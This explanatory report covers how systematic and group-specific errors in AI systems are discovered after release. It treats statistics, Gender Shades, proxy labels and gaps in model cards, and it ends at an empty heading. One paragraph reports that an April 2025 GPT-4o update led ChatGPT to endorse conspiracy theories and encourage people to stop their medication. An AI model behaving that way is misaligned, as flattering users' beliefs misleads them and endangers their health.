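# How Systematic Errors in AI Systems Are Discovered After Deployment, and Why Model Documentation Often Misses Them

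## What systematic errors are and what model documentation is

Systematic errors in artificial intelligence (AI) systems are errors that recur under the same conditions or for the same kind of person. For example, a speech recogniser may mishear most speakers with a certain accent, and it will keep doing so until someone changes the system. Mishearing one speaker because a lorry drove past is a random error that will probably not recur. The companies that build AI systems test them before release and publish some of the results in documents called model cards and system cards. Yet several well-known systematic errors, in products such as face recognition and comment filters, became public only after the systems were in use and people they had failed spoke up.

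### Random, systematic and differential error

A systematic error can affect everyone equally. If its rate differs between groups of people, it is called a differential error, and it raises questions of discrimination. These groups can be broad, such as women, or subgroups defined by several characteristics, such as women over 50.

Three hypothetical systems screen the same 1,000 job applicants, 900 under 50 and 100 aged 50 or over. All the applicants are suitable, but each system wrongly rejects 50 of them.

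| Kind of error | Rejected, under 50 (of 900) | Rejected, 50 and over (of 100) | Rejected, all (of 1,000) | What the rejected applications have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 (5%) | Nothing |
| Systematic, with equal rates | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 (5%) | A two-column layout that the software misreads |
| Differential | 20 (2.2%) | 30 (30%) | 50 (5%) | More than 25 years of work history |

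A company that published only the overall figure would report 5% for all three. The layout fault has nothing to do with age in itself, but it would also become a differential error if older applicants used two-column layouts more often than younger ones.

Real gaps can be as wide as the invented one. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School (2019) studied the automated detection of offensive language in two collections of tweets, 124,779 in all. In one collection, the software wrongly marked 46% of harmless tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as offensive, compared with 9% of those in general American English. In the other collection, the figures were 26% and 5%. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for measuring such gaps, allows them to be stated as differences or ratios, and the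 choice affects how the two collections compare. The ratio is about five to one in both, while the difference is 37 percentage points in the first and 21 in the second.

These were false positives, meaning the software raised an alarm where there was nothing to find. Software can also produce false negatives, where it misses something it should find, and the two errors may affect different people. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a program that detects smiles in photographs in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, the paper that introduced model cards. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Among men as a whole, it more often missed a smile. People also disagree about which error matters more, since those who run a surveillance system want it to miss nobody, while those under surveillance want no false matches.

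### Lost opportunities and worse service

Some errors deny people a job, a loan, a benefit or a school place, which Fairlearn's guide calls an allocation harm. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one person than for another, even though nothing is withheld, as when a speech recogniser transcribes one caller correctly but garbles another's words. The guide also lists stereotyping and erasure, its term for output that treats a group or its works as if they did not exist. Allocation and quality-of-service harms are the easiest to measure, and they are the main concern here because they can be expressed as error rates.

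The same flaw in a model can cause different harms depending on how the model is used. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a service that scores online comments for "toxicity", roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Suppose a model gives a high score to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it hard to discuss any subject that naturally involves the word. If it sends high-scoring comments to moderators first, those comments may be published sooner while other commenters wait. If it reviews every comment and publishes them all in one batch, the flaw may harm no commenter.

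### Providers, deployers and affected people

European law has separate names for those who build an AI system and those who use it. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer, a hospital or a police force, uses a system under its own authority. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and then uses it is both provider and deployer.

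The Act also uses the term "affected persons", but Article 3 does not define it. The term most naturally means anyone a system's output has consequences for, whether or not they use the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), which proposes gathering reports about AI systems from the public, includes loan applicants, patients and the loved ones of chatbot users in this group. Fairlearn gives the example of a person whose payment is wrongly flagged by a fraud detector.

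Many people affected by an AI system never use or see it. A loan applicant, for example, fills in a form and gets a refusal, but never sees the score behind it. The applicant may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one, and so has no reason to look for its documentation.

### What a model card is

Mitchell and colleagues, eight of them at Google and one at the University of Toronto, posted their proposal in 2018 and published it at a conference in January 2019. They wrote that developers had no standard way to report how a model performs, and that the systematic errors then known in commercial models had come to light only after the models were in use and affected users reported them. Their example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later showed with other researchers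 that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among others. Mitchell and colleagues supported their claim about how errors are discovered with well-known cases, but did not count how many errors users reported and how many developers caught themselves.

Their remedy was a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model, with nine sections.

| Section of the card | What the developer should put there |
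|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type; where to send questions or comments |
| Intended use | The uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change how well the model works |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off scores |
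| Evaluation data | The data used for testing, and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least how the data divide between groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, including groups missing from the test data |

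The important demand for differential error is that developers report results by group. The developer of a speech recogniser, for instance, would report the word-error rate (roughly, the share of words that the software gets wrong) for each group of speakers. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and they explained why with a failed American lawsuit of 1976. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, was among those who accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate figures for women and for Black people looked acceptable and would not have shown that Black women had no chance of a job.

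Under the proposal, developers should also list the factors that could plausibly matter, list separately the ones they tested, and explain any difference. The sample card for the smile detector lists skin type as a likely source of error but gives results only by age and gender, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for skin type. A reader of the card can therefore see that nobody had tested how well the detector works on dark skin.

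Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers, organisations choosing a product, policymakers, and also "impacted individuals", who might use a card to seek a remedy. People who do not know which model judged them cannot easily do this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommended outside audits and better channels for user feedback alongside the cards. In practice, some providers have filled in their cards much more carefully than others.

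### From model cards to system cards

Most products contain more than one model, along with many components that are not models. This was the reasoning behind Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which presented a pilot card for the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. An image classifier may help to remove harmful content in one product and to recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone cannot explain how either product affects the people who use it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the technical design: a diagram of the whole system, a model card for each model in it, and a worked example that readers can follow from input to result. The paper also notes that keeping the card current is difficult, and it still is, because developers keep retraining and replacing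 the parts and someone has to update the card each time, largely by hand.

Model cards remained in wide use, mainly among the companies that make models, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards. But for large language models, the longer document became prominent. OpenAI appended one to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and acknowledged both earlier formats as inspiration. The appended document covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. Its list of twelve risks included harms of representation, allocation and quality of service as a single item. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms with different safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong that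 calls it both a "model card" and a "system card". The review describes such documents as covering the safety, alignment and welfare of new models (alignment is, roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend). That description does not mention error rates for different groups of people, which were the original reason for the one-page form.

### What a document written at release could have contained

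Finding an error after release does not show that the provider knew about it, or that nobody could have known. The early history of Perspective, a model that rates how toxic comments are, is an example. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Jigsaw team found that the model did well on its test data, then also audited the labels that human raters had given to the training comments. Users still discovered that it marked harmless comments as toxic when they contained words for race, religion or gender. Fortune (2017) reported that it rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic and gave "I am a man" a very low score. The labels were correct, but most of the training comments containing such words were abusive, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

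Developers can test for this error without any users. Dixon and colleagues wrote friendly and hostile template sentences, inserted various identity terms into each, and compared the model's performance across terms on 77,000 examples. Mitchell and colleagues included results from a similar test in their sample model card for Perspective. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. Jigsaw could have published the version 1 results at launch if someone had thought to run the test.

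Even that card would have left out the dialect gap that the Allen School researchers found. The templates change the identity term but not the grammar, so they measure how a model treats comments about Black people but not comments written in African American English. Because the card lists race among its factors, a hurried reader could easily conclude that the model had passed a test on Black users' own writing. Here too, a suitable test was possible before any complaints, since the researchers used existing collections of tweets.

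Other errors could not have been included in a release document because they arose only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model it had released in May 2024, and users began to complain that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later, as Dai and colleagues recount. Better tests of the update might have caught the problem, but a document written in May 2024 could not have described it. Deployers also use systems in ways the provider did not foresee, and on groups of people the provider's tests did not cover. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the document was "not comprehensive" and said it expected to learn more over time.

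The central question is therefore which errors a provider could have documented at release and which could be discovered only through use, because the remedy depends on the answer. A duty to publish helps with errors that a provider knew about but did not disclose, but it does not reveal errors that no one tested for. If an error depends on a later update or on one hospital's patients, someone has to notice it during use and have a way to report it. Other errors were documented from the start, but deployers did not read about them or did not act on them.

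## Why testing before release misses errors that fall on particular groups

A developer can publish only the errors it knows about, and before release it learns of them mainly through tests. It typically runs the model on several thousand examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and counts the mistakes. Seven common problems can cause such a test to miss an error that falls mostly on one group. Some are matters of arithmetic, which a larger or better-chosen test set would solve. Others lie in the "correct answers" themselves, which more tests of the same kind would not fix.

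### Averages over unequal groups

An overall error rate can hide a wide gap, as it did with the hypothetical job applicants, because it is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by the size of each group:

overall rate = (share of group 1 × error rate of group 1) + (share of group 2 × error rate of group 2) + …

Suppose a system makes errors for 4% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of its users, and for 24% of the remaining 5%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%. A developer who wants to lower that rate has little reason to start with the smaller group. Halving the smaller group's error rate lowers the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points, and cutting the larger group's rate from 4% to 3.3% lowers it by slightly more.

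Separate figures for each group solve this problem, but some fairness measures weight groups by size again. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. On that measure, a 20-point gap for 5% of people counts the same as a 2-point gap for half of them.

### How many people a test needs

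Once a developer splits the results by group, some groups may turn out to be tiny. If a system fails 5 of the 20 older women in a test set, the observed error rate is 25%, but the true rate could be quite different. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

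[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of people tested, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 11% to 47% for 5 errors among 20 people, and from about 23% to 27% for 500 errors among 2,000.

A developer can also work out in advance how many people a test needs in order to tell two error rates apart:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

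The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. The formula requires about 550 people per group to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 4%. If one group is 1% of the population, a random test set needs about 55,000 people to include 550 of its members. The total falls to roughly 36,000 if the calculation accounts for the other group being far larger than necessary. Deliberately recruiting members of the small group is much cheaper. Wide gaps also take far fewer people to detect, and about 45 per group are enough to distinguish 24% from 4%.

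The required sample grows again when the error is a missed case. A diagnostic model can miss only people who have the disease, so the healthy members of a group add nothing to the estimate of how often it misses cases, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*. If one member in ten has the disease, a sample needs 5,500 members of the group to include 550 sick people.

Real audits often rely on much smaller samples. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison between racial groups in hospital data used 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, and the 31 came from only 24 patients. The paper also reports running identical models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic, to check whether each still passed its fairness test. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the pass mark,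 and in none of the 43 where it did not.

Even an extreme result may not be statistically significant when a group is very small. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a difference must be to reach significance in systems that accept or reject people. If a system rejects 30% of the whole population, it must reject at least six members of a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of the population, even rejecting every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

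A test that finds no gap is therefore hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no gap, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small. They built artificial patient data with known gaps and found that the number of significant results depended less on a gap's raw size than on its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect.

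### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are rare but grave, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system that answers a million questions a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. The bound for a small group is much weaker. If 30 of the 3,000 tests involved wheelchair users, the failure rate for them could be as high as 10%.

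These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Testing a chatbot on three thousand polite, well-spelled questions reveals little about how it responds to someone who writes in distress or in a second language.

### Gender Shades

The people in a test set can differ greatly from the people a product is used on. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of face analysis software, began by examining two collections of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released as a geographically diverse benchmark. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

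The two researchers then assembled a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and a mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned population. A dermatologist assigned the faces to the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers grouped as "lighter" (types I to III) and "darker" (types IV to VI). In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

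| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the photographs | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft, error rate | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, error rate | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, error rate | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate that Microsoft's error rate for them was between roughly 16% and 26%. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between their error rate and the rate for lighter-skinned men.

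As in the General Motors case, figures for one characteristic at a time would be misleading for Face++. It made almost no errors on darker-skinned men, but its 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole might suggest otherwise.

The same software would have looked more accurate on the older benchmarks because of the mix of people in them. Applying Microsoft's error rates for the four groups to the mix in IJB-A lowers the overall error rate from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

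To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African photographs, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women in this set. Photo quality was therefore not the full explanation, although the study could not establish whether the errors came from skin colour itself or from face shapes and styles that were scarce in the training data. The study also tested gender classification, not the identification of individuals, which is what police use face recognition for. Later audits checked whether the companies had improved.

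### Groups that nobody has labelled

Buolamwini and Gebru could calculate error rates by skin type only because they had labeled skin type themselves. Developers often lack such labels, since collecting them costs money and raises privacy concerns. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with any information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

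Habit also affects which groups are tested. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI published in four leading venues over ten years. Gender featured in 79.9% of them, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6%, religion in 19.1% and nationality in 13.2%. These figures indicate which groups researchers tend to think of first, although they come from research papers rather than companies' internal tests.

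Even a developer who has every demographic label may have too many subgroups to test reliably. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 subgroups, and testing 550 people in each would require 33,000 people. If the developer runs 60 comparisons and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about three will look significant by chance. Stricter criteria reduce false alarms but require even more people.

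Some subgroups are kinds of medical case rather than social categories. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied diagnoses that group visibly different kinds of case under one label. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, and the test set had only 38 subtle fractures.

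Their most worrying example was a model that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A radiologist who reviewed the mistakes noticed that many of the patients the model missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

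About 80% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and the model did worst on those cases. No label for chest drains existed until the researchers added one.

### Automatic searches for failing groups

Reviewing mistakes by eye is slow, and a reviewer may miss a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried clustering, which groups images by the model's internal numerical description of them. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors and 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors. A radiologist comparing the two clusters could have noticed the difference. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subclasses.

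Such methods are called slice finding. Early versions relied on recorded attributes, and later ones mostly cluster the data without them, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), which applies slice finding to differences between language models. *FairTree* (2026) compares a model's loss across groups. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded answers.

In one of the more thorough recent trials, Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,228 images with unusually detailed records. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes, such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups produced by clustering. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded groups and from 0.10 to 0.98 across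 the clusters.

The method accounts for part of that spread. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it tends to group images that the model classifies as positive. In one such cluster, the model detected 98% of the real cases but also wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy patients. Other clusters were more informative. In one made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of the real cases, and a hospital could have sent those patients' images to a specialist. A table with separate rows for sex and body mass index would not have shown a cluster like this.

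The images in several clusters had no recognisable feature in common. In one cluster, the model detected only 22% of real cases, and none of the recorded attributes explained why. A hospital can still send those images for a second opinion, but a provider cannot easily describe such a group in a model card, and patients cannot tell whether they belong to it.

Other recent work addresses this weakness. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that automatically discovered groups may be meaningless to clinicians, and links its own groups to interpretable characteristics. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains failures using named concepts and found some previously unknown ones, but it requires training an additional model.

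*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) observes that deep networks learn to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to their task. If a model fails because of a subtle difference in how a scanner records images, its internal description of those images may not contain that difference, and clustering cases by that description will then miss it. No search can find a group that has no members in the test data.

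### Proxy labels and the care-management algorithm

All these tests compare the model's output with a recorded answer. If that answer is a poor substitute for what matters, and a worse one for one group than for another, a model can pass every test, including separate tests for each group. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Morse identified the vendor as Optum in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*.

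The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance data, excluding race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the inputs, the scores, the quantity the algorithm was predicting and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely can. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

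Their test was whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

In this equation, R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The algorithm was built to predict medical costs, and it nearly passed when cost was the outcome. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. It failed when the outcome was health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile of risk score had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

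Costs were a biased proxy label for medical need because American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested possible reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

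To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total costs, compared with 26.7% under the model that predicted active chronic conditions.

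Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", Morse reported, because health systems also consider information other than cost when they select patients. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quoted a company spokesman as saying that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients. The hospital's records offer only limited support for this defence. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

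After the researchers contacted the vendor, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. In an experiment, the vendor and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers said only that they hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

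The vendor was able to repeat the analysis, so it had the data to find the problem itself. It would have had to compare its scores with patients' health as well as their costs, but cost was the industry's standard measure. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

Similar substitutions are common elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues point to policing software that predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look, and hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice. Even a physical measurement can be a flawed label. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen levels three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained and tested on such readings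 would repeat the error, and its test results would not show it.

### Different populations and different thresholds

A test can use the right label and still fail to predict how often a model will err at a particular hospital or company. The system with error rates of 4% for one group and 24% for another has an overall error rate of 5% when the second group makes up 5% of the test population. The same system has an overall error rate of 12% at a company where that group makes up 40% of customers. The chest X-ray model would similarly perform worse than it did in testing if used in an emergency department, where most patients with a collapsed lung arrive without a drain.

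Performance within a group can also change from one hospital to another, because hospitals differ in their equipment, record-keeping and patients. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than its developer had reported, and it missed a large share of cases at the recommended alert threshold.

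The threshold matters because many models produce a score, and someone must decide which scores to act on. For example, a hiring model might give suitable applicants from one group an average score of 80 and equally suitable applicants from another group an average of 75, with both groups' scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the provider tests the model with a pass mark of 55, it wrongly rejects 0.6% of suitable applicants from the first group and 2.3% from the second. An employer with many applicants might raise the pass mark to 75, and the model would then wrongly reject 31% and 50%. The provider measured the error rates at 55 accurately, but they are a very poor guide to the error rates at this employer's pass mark.

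Some providers do not give customers access to the threshold. In the *Gender Shades* tests, Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", so their customers could not change the threshold or see how a different one would affect each group. Publishing error rates for each group at several thresholds would help deployers choose one, but a provider still could not anticipate every deployer's population.

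### People whose outcomes nobody sees

When a bank rejects a loan application, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and employers don't find out how rejected candidates would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes it hard to detect when a suitable person has been rejected, which is the error most likely to amount to discrimination.

Suppose a bank accepts 300 of 500 applicants from one group, and 270 of the 300 repay. The bank knows that it wrongly accepted 30 people, but not how many of the 200 it rejected would have repaid. Its false rejection rate, the share of applicants who would have repaid but were rejected, could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 200 would have repaid, to 43% (200 of 470), if all of them would have. If the range for another group is equally wide, the bank cannot tell which group has the higher rate. A larger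 set of past loans would not narrow the range, because it would contain only accepted applicants.

One solution is to accept a random sample of the people the model would reject. If the bank lent to 40 of the 200 and 20 repaid, it could estimate that about 100 of the 200 would have repaid, and that its false rejection rate was about 27%. But the estimate would be uncertain, the bank would lose money on the defaults, and such an experiment is harder to justify when the decision is whether to release a prisoner. The care-management study did not need one, because the hospital continued to treat patients with low scores and record their health.

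### What better testing can remove

Better testing removes some of these causes but only reduces others. To address the rest, testers need information from outside the usual test set.

| Cause | What a provider can do before release | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over unequal groups | Calculate error rates for each group | Nothing, if the labels and numbers are adequate |
| Small samples | Recruit more members of small groups | Subgroups too small to supply enough people |
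| Rare failures | Run more tests and search deliberately for failures | Failures rarer than the tests can detect |
| Groups without labels | Add labels, review mistakes and search automatically | Groups that are absent from the data or that nobody can interpret |
| Proxy labels | Compare outputs with a second, more direct measure | Needs that no one has recorded |
| Different populations or thresholds | Test at several sites and thresholds | Later deployers, patients and settings |
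| Unseen outcomes | Very little with past data alone | Most wrongful rejections, unless a deployer experiments |

*Gender Shades* is near the top of this table. Two researchers used 1,270 public photographs to find an error that three large companies could have found at modest expense. Finding the error in the care-management algorithm depended more on making a different comparison than on including more patients. Wrongful rejections are the hardest errors for the provider to detect, and often only the rejected applicant, who knows their own qualifications or ability to pay, has evidence of one.

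## What model documentation records and what it leaves out

Even a provider that has tested its system well may not publish the results, and most model cards contain none. The largest studies of model cards use those on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models for download. The site offers developers a card template but does not require them to fill it in.

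### What developers write in their cards

In October 2022 the site held about 75,000 models, 32,111 of which had a card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used a keyword search to find which standard sections developers had filled in.

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
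| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew. Developers in an internal Hugging Face study had named the limitations section as one of the two most difficult to write. Documentation was weakest for models that few people used. Models with a card accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, and the most popular ones had much fuller cards, but more than half of the top 100 had no evaluation section.

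Liang and colleagues detected performance scores in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all cards. The scores tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide wide gaps between groups. Liang and colleagues did not count the cards that gave separate results for each group, and a keyword search can miss results under an unusual heading, but the number of such cards must be small. In the limitations sections of the top 100 cards, 89.2% of developers included a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production". A hospital could learn from such a disclaimer that it should not rely on the model, but it would not find out which patients the model would fail.

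Two years later, the site had far more cards, but they contained proportionally less information. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded every card available in July 2024 and looked for sections on risks, limitations, bias and similar subjects.

| Cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
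| With anything of substance in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With a risk section unlike any other | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates. Most of these, 52,983, contained only the template's request for information about risks, which the developer had left unchanged. Others only referred readers to another model's card. In total, about 85% of the risk sections had no real content.

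The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in 2022 to 14%. The share with real content about risks fell much further, from 13% in 2022 (4,179 cards) to 2% in 2024, according to Rao and colleagues. (The paper gives two different totals for the 2022 risk sections, and the other would make the 2022 share 16%.) The number of cards with such content more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, and hardly any of the new ones added information about risks.

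Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones, and that their developers reuse the original risk section. Some reuse is reasonable, because an adapted model often has the same faults as the original. However, further training can change how often a model fails for each group of people, so a copied warning is not evidence that anyone has tested the new model.

### Stated risks and recorded incidents

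Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers mention with past harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news coverage that contained 869 incidents in January 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the risks and incidents into seven categories. On a sample of 50 risks, its choices agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

| Category | Share of risks stated by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
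|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limited ability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot. Fraud and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, many of them involving deepfakes, yet developers rarely mentioned such uses. The figures do not support the claim that developers worry too much about discrimination.

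One problem is that the incidents come from news reports. Journalists readily cover a deepfake of a politician, but a job applicant whom software has wrongly rejected may not know it. The database therefore probably undercounts the errors that deny people jobs, loans or benefits. The cards and the incidents also concern different systems. Language models made up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, whereas the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search that showed almost only men as chief executives.

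Shares of a total can mislead as well. If a database holds 100 incidents, 27 of them about discrimination, and journalists then report 50 new scams, the share for discrimination drops to 18% even though discrimination has not decreased. A list of risks also doesn't forecast how often each will occur, so a developer who writes one line about bias and one about fraud has not predicted that the two will cause equal numbers of incidents.

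The largest category covers insulting output and stereotypes as well as unequal performance across groups, which accounted for only 8% of the stated risks. Many entries were also too vague to use. One developer warned that a model "makes mistakes", another that it "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". A few gave information a deployer could act on, naming the languages or dialects in which their model did worse. Developers evidently know that bias is a risk, since they mention it more than anything else, but their cards usually don't include a measurement of it.

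### What the largest companies disclose

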